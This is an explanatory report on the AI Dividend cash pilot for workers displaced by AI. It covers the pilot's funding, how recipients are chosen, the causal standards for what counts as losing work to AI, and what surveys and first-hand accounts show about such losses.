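# How the AI Dividend pilot identifies workers displaced by AI

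## What the AI Dividend is, and what losing work to AI can mean

The AI Dividend is a small cash program in the United States for people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to artificial intelligence (AI). It pays each recipient about $1,000 a month from private funds and also provides training and mentoring. The organizers launched it on March 25, 2026, according to *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a brief from AICV, a local site in California's Coachella Valley. The first payments went out that week. The program is separate from political plans of the same name, such as the one in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

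The organizers planned for 25 to 50 recipients at first and had nearly 50 by late May, according to Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026). Accounts of the terms differ a little. Coverage in March described $1,000 a month for a year, while in May Business Insider reported "up to" $1,000 and one organizer spoke of six to 12 months. In October, *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, again described about $1,000 a month for a year, with skills training and job coaching.

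Two nonprofits run the program together. The AI Commons Project is a subsidiary of the Fund for Guaranteed Income, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. The Fund started in August 2020, and its flagship project is the Compton Pledge, a cash program in Compton, California. The Fund says the Pledge had paid about $4 million to 800 families by 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Fund for Guaranteed Income*. AICV says the Fund has distributed more than $25 million across all its earlier programs, a much larger scale than this pilot's.

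Its partner, What We Will, is a newer organization. It is a worker center, a group that supports and organizes workers outside a conventional union. Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer and programming instructor, founded it in response to the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026, as part of the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labor organization with chapters in the US and Europe. What We Will describes its approach as "solidarity, not charity". It helps people facing layoffs with benefits and severance negotiations, refers them to lawyers, and campaigns for a stronger public safety net.

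Most of the people it helps do not receive a stipend. Business Insider reported that the program was working with hundreds of laid-off workers, about 270 of them from the software company Oracle, when fewer than 50 people were receiving money.

The organizers want the cash to give participants time to retrain. Nicholas Salazar, the Fund's executive director, told Business Insider that some participants face homelessness and that people without resources can hardly invest in new skills. The immediate goal is for each participant to find another job. Salazar and Cort also hope to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like, and they are collecting data on how the money helps, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month*.

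The organizers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year, or 50 people for six months, with nothing left for staff or training. They set a target of distributing $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 full-year stipends. Business Insider reported that the program "will distribute" $3 million, but the March coverage makes clear that this was a goal, which the organizers meant to reach by pressing the big AI companies to contribute. AICV named Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, as one of the companies they were asking. On the day of the launch, no major AI company had publicly committed any money.

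AI companies have since put large sums into other efforts for workers. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation are partners in RAISE US, a nonprofit that is starting with more than $500 million for education and training (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). Anthropic also pledged an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects and for evaluating public policies (Huamani, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund with labor-market shocks among its priorities, if shareholders approve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a universal basic income if AI lowers the demand for labor more permanently. That would be a compulsory public scheme,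 whereas the AI Dividend's organizers are asking for voluntary gifts.

### Guaranteed income and basic income

Much of the press coverage calls the AI Dividend a basic income program, but the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, does not accept the label. It republished the opening of technology journalist Brian Merchant's early report on the program with a notice that the term as used there "does not meet the BIEN definition".

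BIEN gave no reason, but the AI Dividend goes to a few dozen selected people, and BIEN's *About basic income* defines a basic income as a payment to everyone. Under that definition, the payment must also be periodic, in cash, to individuals, and free of any means test or work requirement. The AI Dividend comes closer on these points. It pays individual workers monthly in cash, and Merchant described the money as "no-strings".

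Salazar also rejects the label, for slightly different reasons. He told Business Insider that a universal basic income is universal, unconditional and "supposed to be permanent", whereas his program runs for a limited time and is conditional because it is only for AI-displaced workers. BIEN uses "unconditional" differently, to mean that there is no means test and no duty to work or look for work. Permanence is not among BIEN's five characteristics.

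"Guaranteed income" is the better term. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* defines it as an unconditional, periodic cash payment to specific residents of a community, typically those below an income threshold. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 such pilots in the US over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia.

The AI Dividend differs from other guaranteed-income programs because it selects people who lost work to AI. Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues, in *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation*, reviewed 105 programs with more than 40,000 beneficiaries. Just over half of the programs selected people by income, and 84 percent had a residence requirement. An applicant can prove an address with a lease and an income with a tax return, but there is no comparable document for the cause of a job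 loss.

A program could avoid the problem by selecting people on need alone, since it wouldn't have to establish why they are out of work. Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Business Insider that scarce public money should go to those who need it most, through well-designed means testing. The AI Dividend can't ignore the cause of job loss as easily, because its appeal to AI companies for money rests on the idea that their products caused the losses.

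### How AI can cost someone work

People use the phrase "lost my job to AI" for different events. In the simplest, software takes over a worker's tasks. For example, a call center installs a voicebot to answer billing questions and dismisses the agents who used to answer them. AICV lists call-center workers in this position among the people the AI Dividend is meant for. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports a similar case, in which some former Oracle employees say the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them.

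AI can also reduce the number of people needed for a job without taking it over completely. A team of ten developers may shrink to seven because coding assistants let seven people ship what ten used to. The three who leave can't point to any program that now does their old job, and their former colleagues are still writing software. A freelance copywriter may lose work without being dismissed, because a regular client starts drafting its product descriptions with a chatbot and stops placing orders.

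In all these cases the AI has to work well enough to satisfy whoever is paying. People can also lose work to AI in two ways that don't require this. A software company may lay off a developer whose tasks nobody has automated, because it wants the salary money for chips and data centers. Or a call-center operator may stop hiring because it expects voicebots to handle most calls by next year, so an applicant misses out on a job that the software can't yet do and may never be able to do. Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies collective action by tech workers, told Bansal that AI companies create a "permission structure" for layoffs when they promise productivity gains and the automation of programmers.

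Finally, an employer may cite AI as the reason for a layoff that AI did not cause, a practice known as AI washing. For example, a publisher that has lost its advertisers might dismiss a copywriter and tell shareholders that AI made the post redundant. Its announcement may read exactly like one from a publisher that did replace its writers with AI.

The routes are hard to tell apart from a short description. Bansal writes that employers had let more than 150,000 tech workers go in 2026 by mid-June, and explicitly attributes some of these firings to companies' "increased focus on artificial intelligence". That phrase could equally describe a developer whose tasks an AI system now performs, one whose employer now spends the salary on servers, or one whose manager expects a future AI model to do the work.

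People can also lose work to AI without being dismissed. According to Moneywise, Cort said the few jobs her programming students had found were often "demeaning", involving repetitive reviewing and checking AI-written code instead of real engineering. Someone in such a job has an income but may still have lost a better job.

### What would have happened without AI

If being displaced by AI means losing work that a person would have had without AI, every route above counts except AI washing. That includes the layoffs in which AI does none of the work. This definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to them if nobody had adopted AI. That unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual.

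Whether AI displaced the call-center agent depends on whether we imagine only her employer going without it or every call center doing so. Suppose a rival call center also has voicebots and charges half the price. If her employer alone had refused to install them, it would have lost the contract and she would have lost her job anyway, so by that comparison AI made no difference to her. But she would still be answering billing questions if no call center had voicebots. This wider comparison presumably suits an aid program for people displaced by AI, since the program is concerned with AI in general. A worker with a grievance against one employer may need the narrower one.

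AI can also make a layoff happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Cort told Business Insider that many of the laid-off workers she meets have experience that doesn't match what the market demands. Some may have spent many years on one part of an old Java code base. The employer of such a developer might have retired the product in two years even without AI. If AI brings the layoff forward to this year, the developer loses two years of pay, which is a real loss but much smaller than losing a career.

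Lost opportunities are harder still to establish, because the counterfactual has two parts. Dean Grey, an AI Dividend recipient, drove trucks before moving into tech. He attended several coding bootcamps and worked a short contract, then sent hundreds of applications without getting a job. He lost a particular job to AI only if an employer dropped a vacancy because of AI and would otherwise have hired him for it. If 200 people would have applied for that vacancy, the employer would have rejected 199 of them anyway. Grey clearly struggled to find work, but probably nobody can know which job, if any, he lost to AI.

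### How strong a cause AI has to be

Even knowing what would have happened without AI would not settle every case, because most layoffs have more than one cause. People who say that someone lost a job to AI may mean one of three things. AI may be a contributing cause, even if the other causes would have been enough. It may be a necessary cause, so that the loss would not have happened without it. Or it may be the main cause, outweighing all the others. Defining displacement as losing work one would have had without AI uses the necessary-cause standard, but everyday speech is often looser.

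A hypothetical layoff shows how much depends on the choice. A call center has 100 agents. In one month it loses a retail client whose calls kept 30 agents busy, and it installs a voicebot to handle an airline client's calls, which kept another 20 busy. Any agent can handle any client's calls, so the company dismisses the 50 who joined most recently. Unlike in a real layoff, we know for certain what would have happened otherwise. The company would have dismissed only the 30 newest agents if it hadn't installed the voicebot, and only the 20 newest if it hadn't lost the retail client.

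Dana was the 40th newest agent and Luis was the 10th newest. Both lost their jobs on the same day for the same stated reasons.

| Standard | Dana (40th newest) | Luis (10th newest) | Qualifying agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributed | yes | yes | up to 50 |
| AI was necessary | yes | no | 20 |
| AI was the main cause | no | no | 0 |

Without the voicebot, Dana would have kept her job, so AI was necessary to her loss. Luis would have lost his job anyway, because the loss of the client was enough to eliminate it. Neither qualifies under the third standard, since the lost client accounted for 30 of the 50 job losses and the voicebot for 20. At the AI Dividend's rate, a year of stipends would cost $600,000 for all 50 agents and $240,000 for the 20. The program's opening budget of $300,000 would cover only the 20.

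Each standard has problems. Either the voicebot or the lost client alone would have been enough for Luis to lose his job. Neither was necessary, so the necessary-cause standard oddly implies that neither caused his job loss. The contributing standard avoids this problem but is unclear in some cases. For example, the 25th newest agent would have lost her job because of the lost client alone, but not because of the voicebot alone. The voicebot was part of the company's reason for cutting 50 people, but it made no difference to her, so one can argue either way about whether it contributed. This is why the table lists "up to 50".

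The main-cause standard requires a way to compare causes, and counting the jobs lost to each is only one way. Someone who cared about lasting losses might rank the two causes the other way round, because clients sometimes come back, while the airline's calls have probably gone to the voicebot permanently. Merchant describes the AI Dividend's recipients as workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities "to AI", which fits all three standards.

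## How the organizers choose recipients

The organizers have to decide whether each applicant lost work "to AI". Applicants for the stipend fill in a survey on the AI Commons Project's website, and the organization contacts those who qualify, according to Moneywise. According to Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?*, applicants use the survey to describe how AI has disrupted their work. The project's team then assesses who is eligible, Merchant reported in March in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine.

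The team selects recipients on a rolling basis. This gets money out quickly, which matters to someone behind on rent, but it makes it harder to allocate places fairly. The team has to decide on each application without knowing how strong later ones will be, so someone in moderate need in March may take a place that would have gone to a worse-off applicant in June. The program had nearly 50 recipients by late May, the top of its planned range, so later applicants have probably had to wait for new money or for someone to leave.

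The organizers evidently look for candidates themselves as well as taking applications. In *I'm an early participant in a UBI program that helps workers displaced by AI* (2026), an essay Business Insider wrote up from a conversation with Dean Grey, a recipient, he recalls that AI Commons approached him, though he may have filled in the survey afterwards.

Much of the assessment is not public. Neither the press coverage nor What We Will's own pages give an income limit, a residence rule, a minimum time out of work or a list of required documents. They also give no causal standard, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has to be the main cause of a loss or only one of several.

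The team may check applicants by asking for a dismissal letter or last year's income in the survey and by interviewing them before deciding. The organizers have also worked on similar programs. The Fund for Guaranteed Income has run cash programs since 2020, and Cort has built software for basic income pilots and government benefits programs, according to Union of the Future Unemployed, a January 2026 funding application for the group that became What We Will.

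### Who the program is meant for

The organizers have not published eligibility criteria, so the best guide is how they and reporters describe the intended recipients. These descriptions differ on how large a role AI must have played in a worker's displacement.

| Description | Where it appears | Must AI have cost the person work? |
|---|---|---|
| People who have "lost pay, jobs, or opportunities to AI" | Merchant, March | Yes, but lower pay or a missed job is enough |
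| Call-center workers "replaced by AI voicebots" | AICV, March | Yes, and AI must now do the work |
| Knowledge workers "impacted by AI disruption" | Cort to Merchant, March | Unclear |
| Entry-level workers "having difficulty finding a job in an automated world" | Business Insider, May | No |
| "AI-displaced workers" | Salazar to Business Insider, May | Yes |

A copywriter might keep all her clients but earn half as much per page because they now send her chatbot drafts to edit. She fits Merchant's description because she has lost pay to AI. AICV's brief lists copywriters "replaced by AI writing tools", which she hasn't been, but also knowledge workers "broadly disrupted by automation", which could include her. Whether she can get the stipend depends on whether the AI Commons team counts lost pay or requires AI to have replaced her.

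Merchant's wording is probably closest to what the organizers intended, because he interviewed both Cort and Salazar and published in the week of the first payments. AICV published a secondhand summary, and the wording about voicebots and writing tools that replaced people may be the summarizer's own. Business Insider's phrase about an "automated world" is a reporter's paraphrase. A rejected applicant couldn't require the program to follow any of these descriptions.

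### Who received the first stipends

Cort told Merchant that the program was "not only for tech workers". She said it focused strongly on call-center workers, copywriters, journalists, data annotators (people who label the material used to train AI), creative workers and other knowledge workers. Many of the first recipients, however, were low-income tech workers, aspiring software engineers who could not find work, or laid-off tech workers who had not found a job for over a year.

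Since "many" does not mean "all", the organizers may have paid some copywriters and call-center agents from the beginning. No occupational breakdown seems to be public. But two months later, Business Insider still described the program as one for tech workers and entry-level job seekers, and the only recipient it quoted was a programmer.

Cort gave Merchant two reasons for the tilt: AI had hit software engineering especially hard, and many of her own students had pressing needs. Neither reason explains how the team would know that a particular student had lost a job because of AI.

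The three descriptions of early recipients also differ in their connection to AI. A low income indicates need but is not evidence of its cause. An aspiring engineer who never found work may have lost an opportunity, but probably not one that can be identified.

The tech workers who had been jobless for over a year when payments began in late March 2026 may not have lost their jobs to AI. Union of the Future Unemployed itself lists other causes of the tech layoffs, including corrections after over-hiring in the pandemic and general economic uncertainty. For example, a software tester might have been laid off in 2024 because her employer hired too many people in 2021. If other companies have since stopped hiring testers because of AI, that could explain why she is still looking for work. An assessor who asks only about the layoff would turn her down, but might accept her after asking about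 the whole period since.

### How people hear of it

The make-up of the cohort depends on who applies as well as whom the team picks. If 500 people apply, 400 of them from tech, and the team accepts one in ten from every occupation, 40 of the 50 recipients will be tech workers even though the team did not favor them.

The organizers' contacts would produce this kind of imbalance. Cort has taught programming at Per Scholas, Future Code, the NYC Tech Talent Pipeline and Hack Reactor, which prepare people for tech careers. In January 2026 her group planned to reach more than 300 workers through the Tech Workers Coalition, bootcamp alumni channels, LinkedIn, Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum popular with tech employees. Jennifer Tovar, one of her former Hack Reactor students, had lost a job at the investment company Vanguard the year before. Union of the Future Unemployed calls Tovar the project's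 first "unemployed worker-leader", and she began contacting others in the same position.

A month before the first payments, the group held an online mass call with laid-off workers from Amazon and the Washington Post Tech Guild, a union. The invitation, What We Will's *Join Our Mass Call* (2026), addressed people who were unemployed or worried about layoffs "in the tech sector". Bansal reported that after Oracle's layoffs in the spring, Cort helped workers from several countries form a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members. Everyone in that channel had a close link to the organizers of a cash program, though most can't have received a stipend.

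What We Will also monitors the WARN notices that larger US employers must give before a mass layoff, so it can reach workers before they lose their jobs. This should bring in people from many industries, but it will miss a freelance journalist who stops getting commissions or a graduate who can't find a job, because no employer files a notice about either.

This need not be favoritism, since a new organization with little money starts with the people it knows. What We Will says openly that it is focusing first on tech workers and hopes to add call-center workers, journalists and creative workers later. That plan is for its own membership, while the stipend's stated audience was broader from the start. Press coverage in March will have carried the survey's address well beyond Cort's network, but it is unknown how many call-center agents saw it and applied.

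### Dean Grey's case

Grey is the only recipient whose history is public in any detail. After university in Massachusetts, he worked mostly in management and then spent about four years in trucking. He saved up, attended Hack Reactor and joined a company that trains people for jobs with its large clients. He had expected to start work right away, but hiring had slowed by the time he finished, and he spent about five months on a waiting list. He then got a fixed-term contract with Infosys, an Indian IT services company, with no real prospect of promotion.

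When it ended, he sent hundreds of applications. They led to a handful of phone screenings and two video interviews, neither of which got him to a second round. Many companies never replied. Unemployment benefits helped for a time, but he used up his savings, took gig work and temporary jobs, filled in online surveys for money, and fell behind on all his bills.

The evidence of Grey's need is strong. He could document nearly all of it with bank statements, overdue bills and benefit records, and an assessor could see that $1,000 a month would make a large difference to him without settling any question about AI.

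The evidence that AI displaced Grey is weaker and mostly concerns the job market he was trying to enter. He says that companies had become "obsessed with AI" by the time he finished training, and that entry-level jobs were disappearing. He was a junior programmer, and Cort sees employers' use of AI as a reason why such programmers can't find work. But Grey doesn't say that an AI system took over his tasks at Infosys, and his contract there was for a fixed period, so its end doesn't show that AI replaced him. A hiring slowdown unrelated to AI would also have led to a long wait, few interviews and many unanswered applications, as would a lack of experience. Business Insider's summary was that "his skills couldn't land him a position".

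Whether he qualifies therefore depends on how the criteria are worded. He is an entry-level worker who has difficulty finding a job, and he may well have lost opportunities to AI, if the state of his profession can show this. On the evidence he gives, he did not lose an existing job because of AI. The AI Commons team may know more than he told Business Insider, for example that Infosys ended his project because of a new tool. If it doesn't, it must have accepted the general condition of the entry-level market as enough, at least for someone in serious difficulty.

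Grey also attended a bootcamp where Cort taught. If she taught him, that could explain how AI Commons found him, but neither Business Insider article indicates that she did.

### What recipients get, and for how long

Between March and May, the published terms changed from $1,000 a month for a year to "up to" $1,000 a month for six to 12 months. Merchant reported in March that the payments would run through 2026 and into 2027.

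The March description of the money as "no-strings" is compatible with Salazar's remark in May that the program is "conditional", since he was talking only about who can get in. "No-strings" normally means that recipients can spend the money as they like once they are in. It is less clear whether they have to take part in the training. Grey's mornings start with a short team meeting about what everyone is building, and he sees mentors every week. He is glad of the routine and doesn't describe it as a duty, but no public account establishes whether someone who stopped coming would keep the stipend, or whether payments end when a recipient finds a job.

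The other changes are real, and the opening budget of $300,000 may explain them.

| Recipients | Monthly stipend | Months | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,000 | 12 | $300,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | 6 | $300,000 |
| 50 | $500 | 12 | $300,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | 12 | $600,000 |

The organizers could afford the full March terms for 25 people but not for 50. With nearly 50 recipients by late May, they needed to find almost $300,000 more, shorten some stipends or reduce the amounts. This may explain the terms "six to 12 months" and "up to $1,000," which allow for shorter or smaller stipends. The organizers have not given this as their reason, and there are other possible reasons. For instance, they might pay less to people who still have some income, in which case need would affect the size of the stipend as well as the choice of recipients.

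These sums leave nothing for running costs. Union of the Future Unemployed budgeted $140,000 for the group's first-year staff of one full-time outreach organizer and two part-time workers. The stipend fund may not have to cover any of that, since the two nonprofits can raise money separately. But if a tenth of the $300,000 went to administration, the rest would pay for only 22 full-year stipends.

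The $3 million target was far more ambitious. To reach it between March and December 2026, the program would have had to pay 300 people $1,000 a month from the start, but in late May it was paying nearly 50.

### Need, occupation or cause

The pilot has so few places that being displaced by AI can't be enough to get a stipend, so something else must determine who gets money rather than advice. In May, the organizers were helping about 270 laid-off Oracle workers. Even if all of them had lost their jobs to AI and nobody else had applied, fewer than one in five could have had a place.

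Suppose one place is left and three people want it. Marta is a copywriter whose main client has told her in writing that a chatbot now does her work, but her husband earns enough for them both. Joe is a junior developer who has been sleeping in his car since his last contract ended, and he doesn't know why nobody will hire him. Ana lost a warehouse job when the site closed, and she is as badly off as Joe. If the organizers chose by whether AI had taken the person's work, they would choose Marta. If they chose by need alone, they would have no reason to prefer Joe to Ana. They would have to consider both need and occupation to choose Joe over the other two.

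The first recipients seem similar to Joe. They mostly work in tech or want to, and the organizers stress their low incomes, long unemployment and, in some cases, homelessness. There are few facts to go on, but most likely the organizers decide who is eligible based on applicants' occupations and their own accounts of how AI has affected them, then choose whom to pay based on need.

The group's other plans also did not select people by whether AI had caused their layoff. Union of the Future Unemployed proposed to sort people who asked for emergency help after a layoff by their immediate needs, role, tenure, visa status, severance, company and location. It also wanted to help federal workers who had lost their jobs in the cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, which were a political decision. Its proposal for wider unemployment insurance would cover workers in "AI-exposed roles",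 so eligibility would depend on occupation. These plans were for other services, so the organizers may well ask more about AI when choosing AI Dividend recipients.

A pilot this small has good reason to check only lightly whether AI caused each applicant's job loss, because checking costs money that could go to recipients. If a serious investigation took ten hours per applicant at $40 an hour, investigating 250 applicants would cost $100,000, a third of the opening budget and more than eight full-year stipends. The findings might still be unclear, since the employer usually holds the best evidence and has no duty to share it with a charity.

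Wrongly rejecting an applicant also does more harm than wrongly accepting one. If the team wrongly accepts someone like Joe, up to $12,000 goes to a person who badly needs it but lost work for some other reason. If it wrongly rejects him, he keeps living in his car because he couldn't prove that AI displaced him, which economists also find hard to prove. Demanding paperwork would also put off some people who qualify. Only 61 percent of eligible unemployed workers claim unemployment benefits, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in Union of the Future Unemployed, and about a third of those who don't claim them say they want to avoid the red tape.

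The case weakens as the program grows. A fund with $3 million from AI companies would have to answer donors who ask whether their products put these people out of work. It would also attract more applicants, and people who lost their jobs for other reasons would have an incentive to mention AI. Investigating everyone might still be too expensive, but publishing the criteria would cost almost nothing. Some applicants would tailor their answers to the criteria, but others, like the copywriter on half pay, would learn whether it was worth applying.

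### What the organizers will learn from the pilot

Moneywise reported that the organizers are collecting data on how the money helps recipients, but they do not appear to have published a list of what they measure. Employment is a likely measure, since Salazar's stated goal is for participants to find another job, but the organizers would need to define which jobs count. Cort told Merchant that the program might have to recommend careers in healthcare or the skilled trades to some people, so a programmer who retrains as an electrician could count as a success.

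It will be hard to tell how much of any success is due to the cash, because recipients also get mentoring, training and projects to put on their résumés. Grey credits the structure and company as well as the money. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants could be misleading. If the team picks the people in the deepest trouble, recipients may find work more slowly than the applicants who were turned away, and the stipend would look harmful even if it helped. A lottery among eligible applicants would avoid this problem, but no account of the program mentions one.

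Even if the organizers compared 50 recipients with 50 similar people who got nothing, they could detect only a very large effect on employment. If about half of each group found work, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points either way. The organizers could still learn a good deal from interviews about how recipients use the money and what else they need.

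No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Anyone who started a six-month stipend in late March would have received the last payment in August, so the organizers may already know how some of the first recipients are doing. The first full-year stipends run until early 2027.

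## What workers can report about their own job loss

Applicants to the AI Dividend describe in a survey how AI has disrupted their work. They have observed some of this directly. A call-center agent knows when her company installed a voicebot, which calls it took over and whether her supervisor had her correct its mistakes. A copywriter knows when a client cut his rate per page or began sending him chatbot drafts to edit. But neither of them witnessed the decision to do without them, so they have to infer the motive. Job seekers see even less. Someone who never gets a reply can't tell whether the company dropped the vacancy because of AI, hired a stronger candidate or didn't read the application.

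Workers can accurately report what an employer told them about their job loss without knowing whether it was true. For example, a designer whose manager says that software will do her job can repeat what he said, but she can't observe the workplace after her last day, which is when it would start to become clear whether the software can do the work.

### Four first-hand accounts

In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog a freelance writer who had lost their main client that day. The client, a marketer, had emailed to say that AI's work wasn't nearly as good as the writer's but that he couldn't ignore the profit margin. This is about the strongest evidence a worker can have, because the email came from the person who made the decision, at the time he made it, and he apparently still needed copy. An assessor would want to see the email itself, and might ask whether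 the marketer was short of money and would soon have cut his orders anyway.

Smith (2025), in *‘They said it was more cost effective’*, interviewed two young workers for the magazine Dazed. One of them, Imogene, ran social media for a sustainability company. She recalls that when the company made her redundant, it told her it had bought AI software in January that could "supposedly" do her job. An assessor could check whether the company bought the software, but her account doesn't establish whether the software took over her planning, content and analytics after she left.

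Liv, the other worker, wrote blog posts and product descriptions for an agency in Leeds, England. She saw more of how her tasks changed but has weaker evidence of why she was fired. In 2024 her managers encouraged her to use ChatGPT, and her job essentially became proofreading its output. They then put her on a performance plan and fired her within weeks. She later learned that the agency had hired an "AI specialist" as head of content. The sequence fits replacement by AI, but Liv has to infer that the performance plan was a pretext. It would help to know who writes the product descriptions now and whether the agency's other writers kept their jobs.

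*How AI replaced me* (Uchino-Beach, 2026) describes a layoff that the company clearly attributed to AI, though there was another obvious possible explanation. Uchino-Beach helped school districts use the software of an education-technology company, which dismissed 40 people, about a fifth of its staff, at once. An hour after she lost her job, the chief executive read the remaining staff a script, written by Claude, about "replacing these roles with AI". The company had been requiring more and more AI use for months. From April, employees also had to log their results, obstacles and priorities every week in an app that the chief executive had made with AI.

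But sales were down on the previous year, customers were unhappy and the company was missing its own deadlines. Any of these might have led to layoffs without AI. Uchino-Beach also doubts that AI could do a job that depends on relationships with teachers and administrators, and from what former colleagues tell her, the company isn't sure either. If she would have lost her job because of falling sales alone, AI was at most a contributing cause, regardless of what the chief executive read out.

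Merchant has published many more accounts like these in his series *AI Killed My Job*. In *Willison on Merchant's "Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry"*, an online discussion thread, Willison objected that Merchant had asked for stories from people who had lost their jobs to AI, so those were the stories he got. In the same thread, a copywriter for software companies said that clients try to fix AI-written text themselves, give up, and hire the copywriter at full rates. Willison's objection is a good reason not to use the series to estimate how many jobs were lost, but it doesn't make any single account less credible. Applicants to the AI Dividend are probably self-selected in a similar way, since people who don't suspect that AI caused their job loss have little reason to apply.

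### How many workers report a loss

Surveys can reach people who never volunteered a story. Three surveys from 2026 produced figures between 1 and 53 percent, largely because their questions and respondents differed.

The lowest figure comes from the polling company Gallup, which asked people still out of work after a layoff to give the primary reason for it in their own words. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that only 1 percent named AI or automation. According to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026), the February survey reached more than 23,000 workers, of whom 660 were unemployed, so 1 percent is at most about seven people. Workers were counted only if they thought of AI without a prompt and put it ahead of every other cause, which is close to the main-cause standard. Many respondents named restructuring,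 cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced those decisions without the workers knowing.

In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, describes a survey that the polling company YouGov ran for him from July 30 to August 4, 2026. It asked 1,250 employed US adults whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, and gave the automation of their previous tasks as an example. About 3 percent said yes, about as many were unsure, and 95 percent said no. More people reported gains. Six percent said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent said they had won a promotion or advancement that they connected with AI.

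Three percent of 1,250 is about 38 people. If one in a hundred respondents who hadn't lost a job to AI wrongly said yes, about a third of the reported losses would be errors. The survey also left out everyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, the people the AI Dividend is mainly meant to reach. Freelancers who had lost a client may have answered no because they hadn't lost "a job". Dixon writes that workers can hardly know for sure whether AI is responsible for a job change.

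The highest figure, 53 percent, comes from Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026). On July 29, Resume Genius, which sells résumé software, polled 1,000 people who had lost a job in the previous two years through downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts. Twenty-two percent said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced them. Another 31 percent suspected that AI was involved but had no confirmation, and 47 percent did not believe it had played a role. The headline figure combines the first two groups, and AI only has to have contributed to a job loss for it to count.

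| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| James and Pendell | People still jobless after a layoff | AI as the primary reason, unprompted | 1% |
| Dixon | People with jobs | A job lost "due to AI" since 2023 | about 3% |
| Resume Genius | People laid off within two years | AI or automation played any role | 53% |

Dixon's 3 percent is a share of all workers with jobs, most of whom have not lost one recently, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures. The gap between Gallup and Resume Genius is harder to explain. Someone whose employer said that automation had replaced them would presumably give that as the primary reason, yet 22 percent of the Resume Genius sample reported that their employer said this and 1 percent of the Gallup sample named AI at all. The prompt in the Resume Genius poll and the five months between the surveys may each account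 for some of the difference.

Gallup's figure is the better guide to what laid-off workers think of first, but an assessor would learn more from the Resume Genius answers because they separate what people heard from what they suspect. Suspicion varied much more with age than reports of being told by an employer. Among respondents aged 18 to 29, 39 percent suspected AI without confirmation and 27 percent had heard it from their employers. Among those aged 46 to 61, the shares were 25 and 21 percent. Younger workers may hold jobs that AI affects more, or they may be readier to suspect it.

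### Fear of a loss that has not happened

Far more people expect to lose work to AI than say they already have. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the US in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. They asked for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, "that you will lose your job due to generative AI" within two years. The average answer was 20 percent. People who used AI at work gave an average of 25 percent, and those who didn't gave 18 percent.

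These averages are based on less data than the survey's size suggests. The researchers left the question out of the first wave, and in the next four waves they asked only people who used AI at work. They did not ask everyone until March 2026.

Twenty percent is very high. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent, which would compound to about 24 percent over two years. People probably don't choose a number with much care when they have to put one on a vague worry. Taken literally, the two surveys would mean that workers expect AI to cause most job losses.

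Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with data on job postings and layoffs and found no statistically significant effect in the occupations most exposed to AI. They conclude that the fears "are not borne out", which is too strong because their layoff data end in 2025, while workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting through March 2028. They acknowledge that workers may be correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet, or may be misreading their own experience with the tools.

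Experience with AI does seem to shape workers' fear of losing their jobs to it. Within the same broad occupation, people who used AI for ten more hours a week rated their risk about three percentage points higher. The more worried users were more likely to use it for programming and less likely to use it for writing. Professional writers may still be worried, since many people who use AI to draft text write only as a side task.

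Gallup found that 27 percent of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup asked about technology in general, not only AI.

Interviews can fail to separate fear of job loss from actual loss. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analyzed interviews with 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that one fifth voiced concern about economic displacement, though nobody had asked them about it directly. Claude classified the answers, and anyone who didn't mention the subject counted as unconcerned. The measure of job threat also combined people who said AI was already replacing them or greatly reducing their role with people who expected this soon. An illustrator who has lost all her clients would count the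 same as an accountant who is nervous about next year. An aid program that pays for losses needs to tell these cases apart, so it should ask applicants what has already happened and when.

### How an honest account can be wrong

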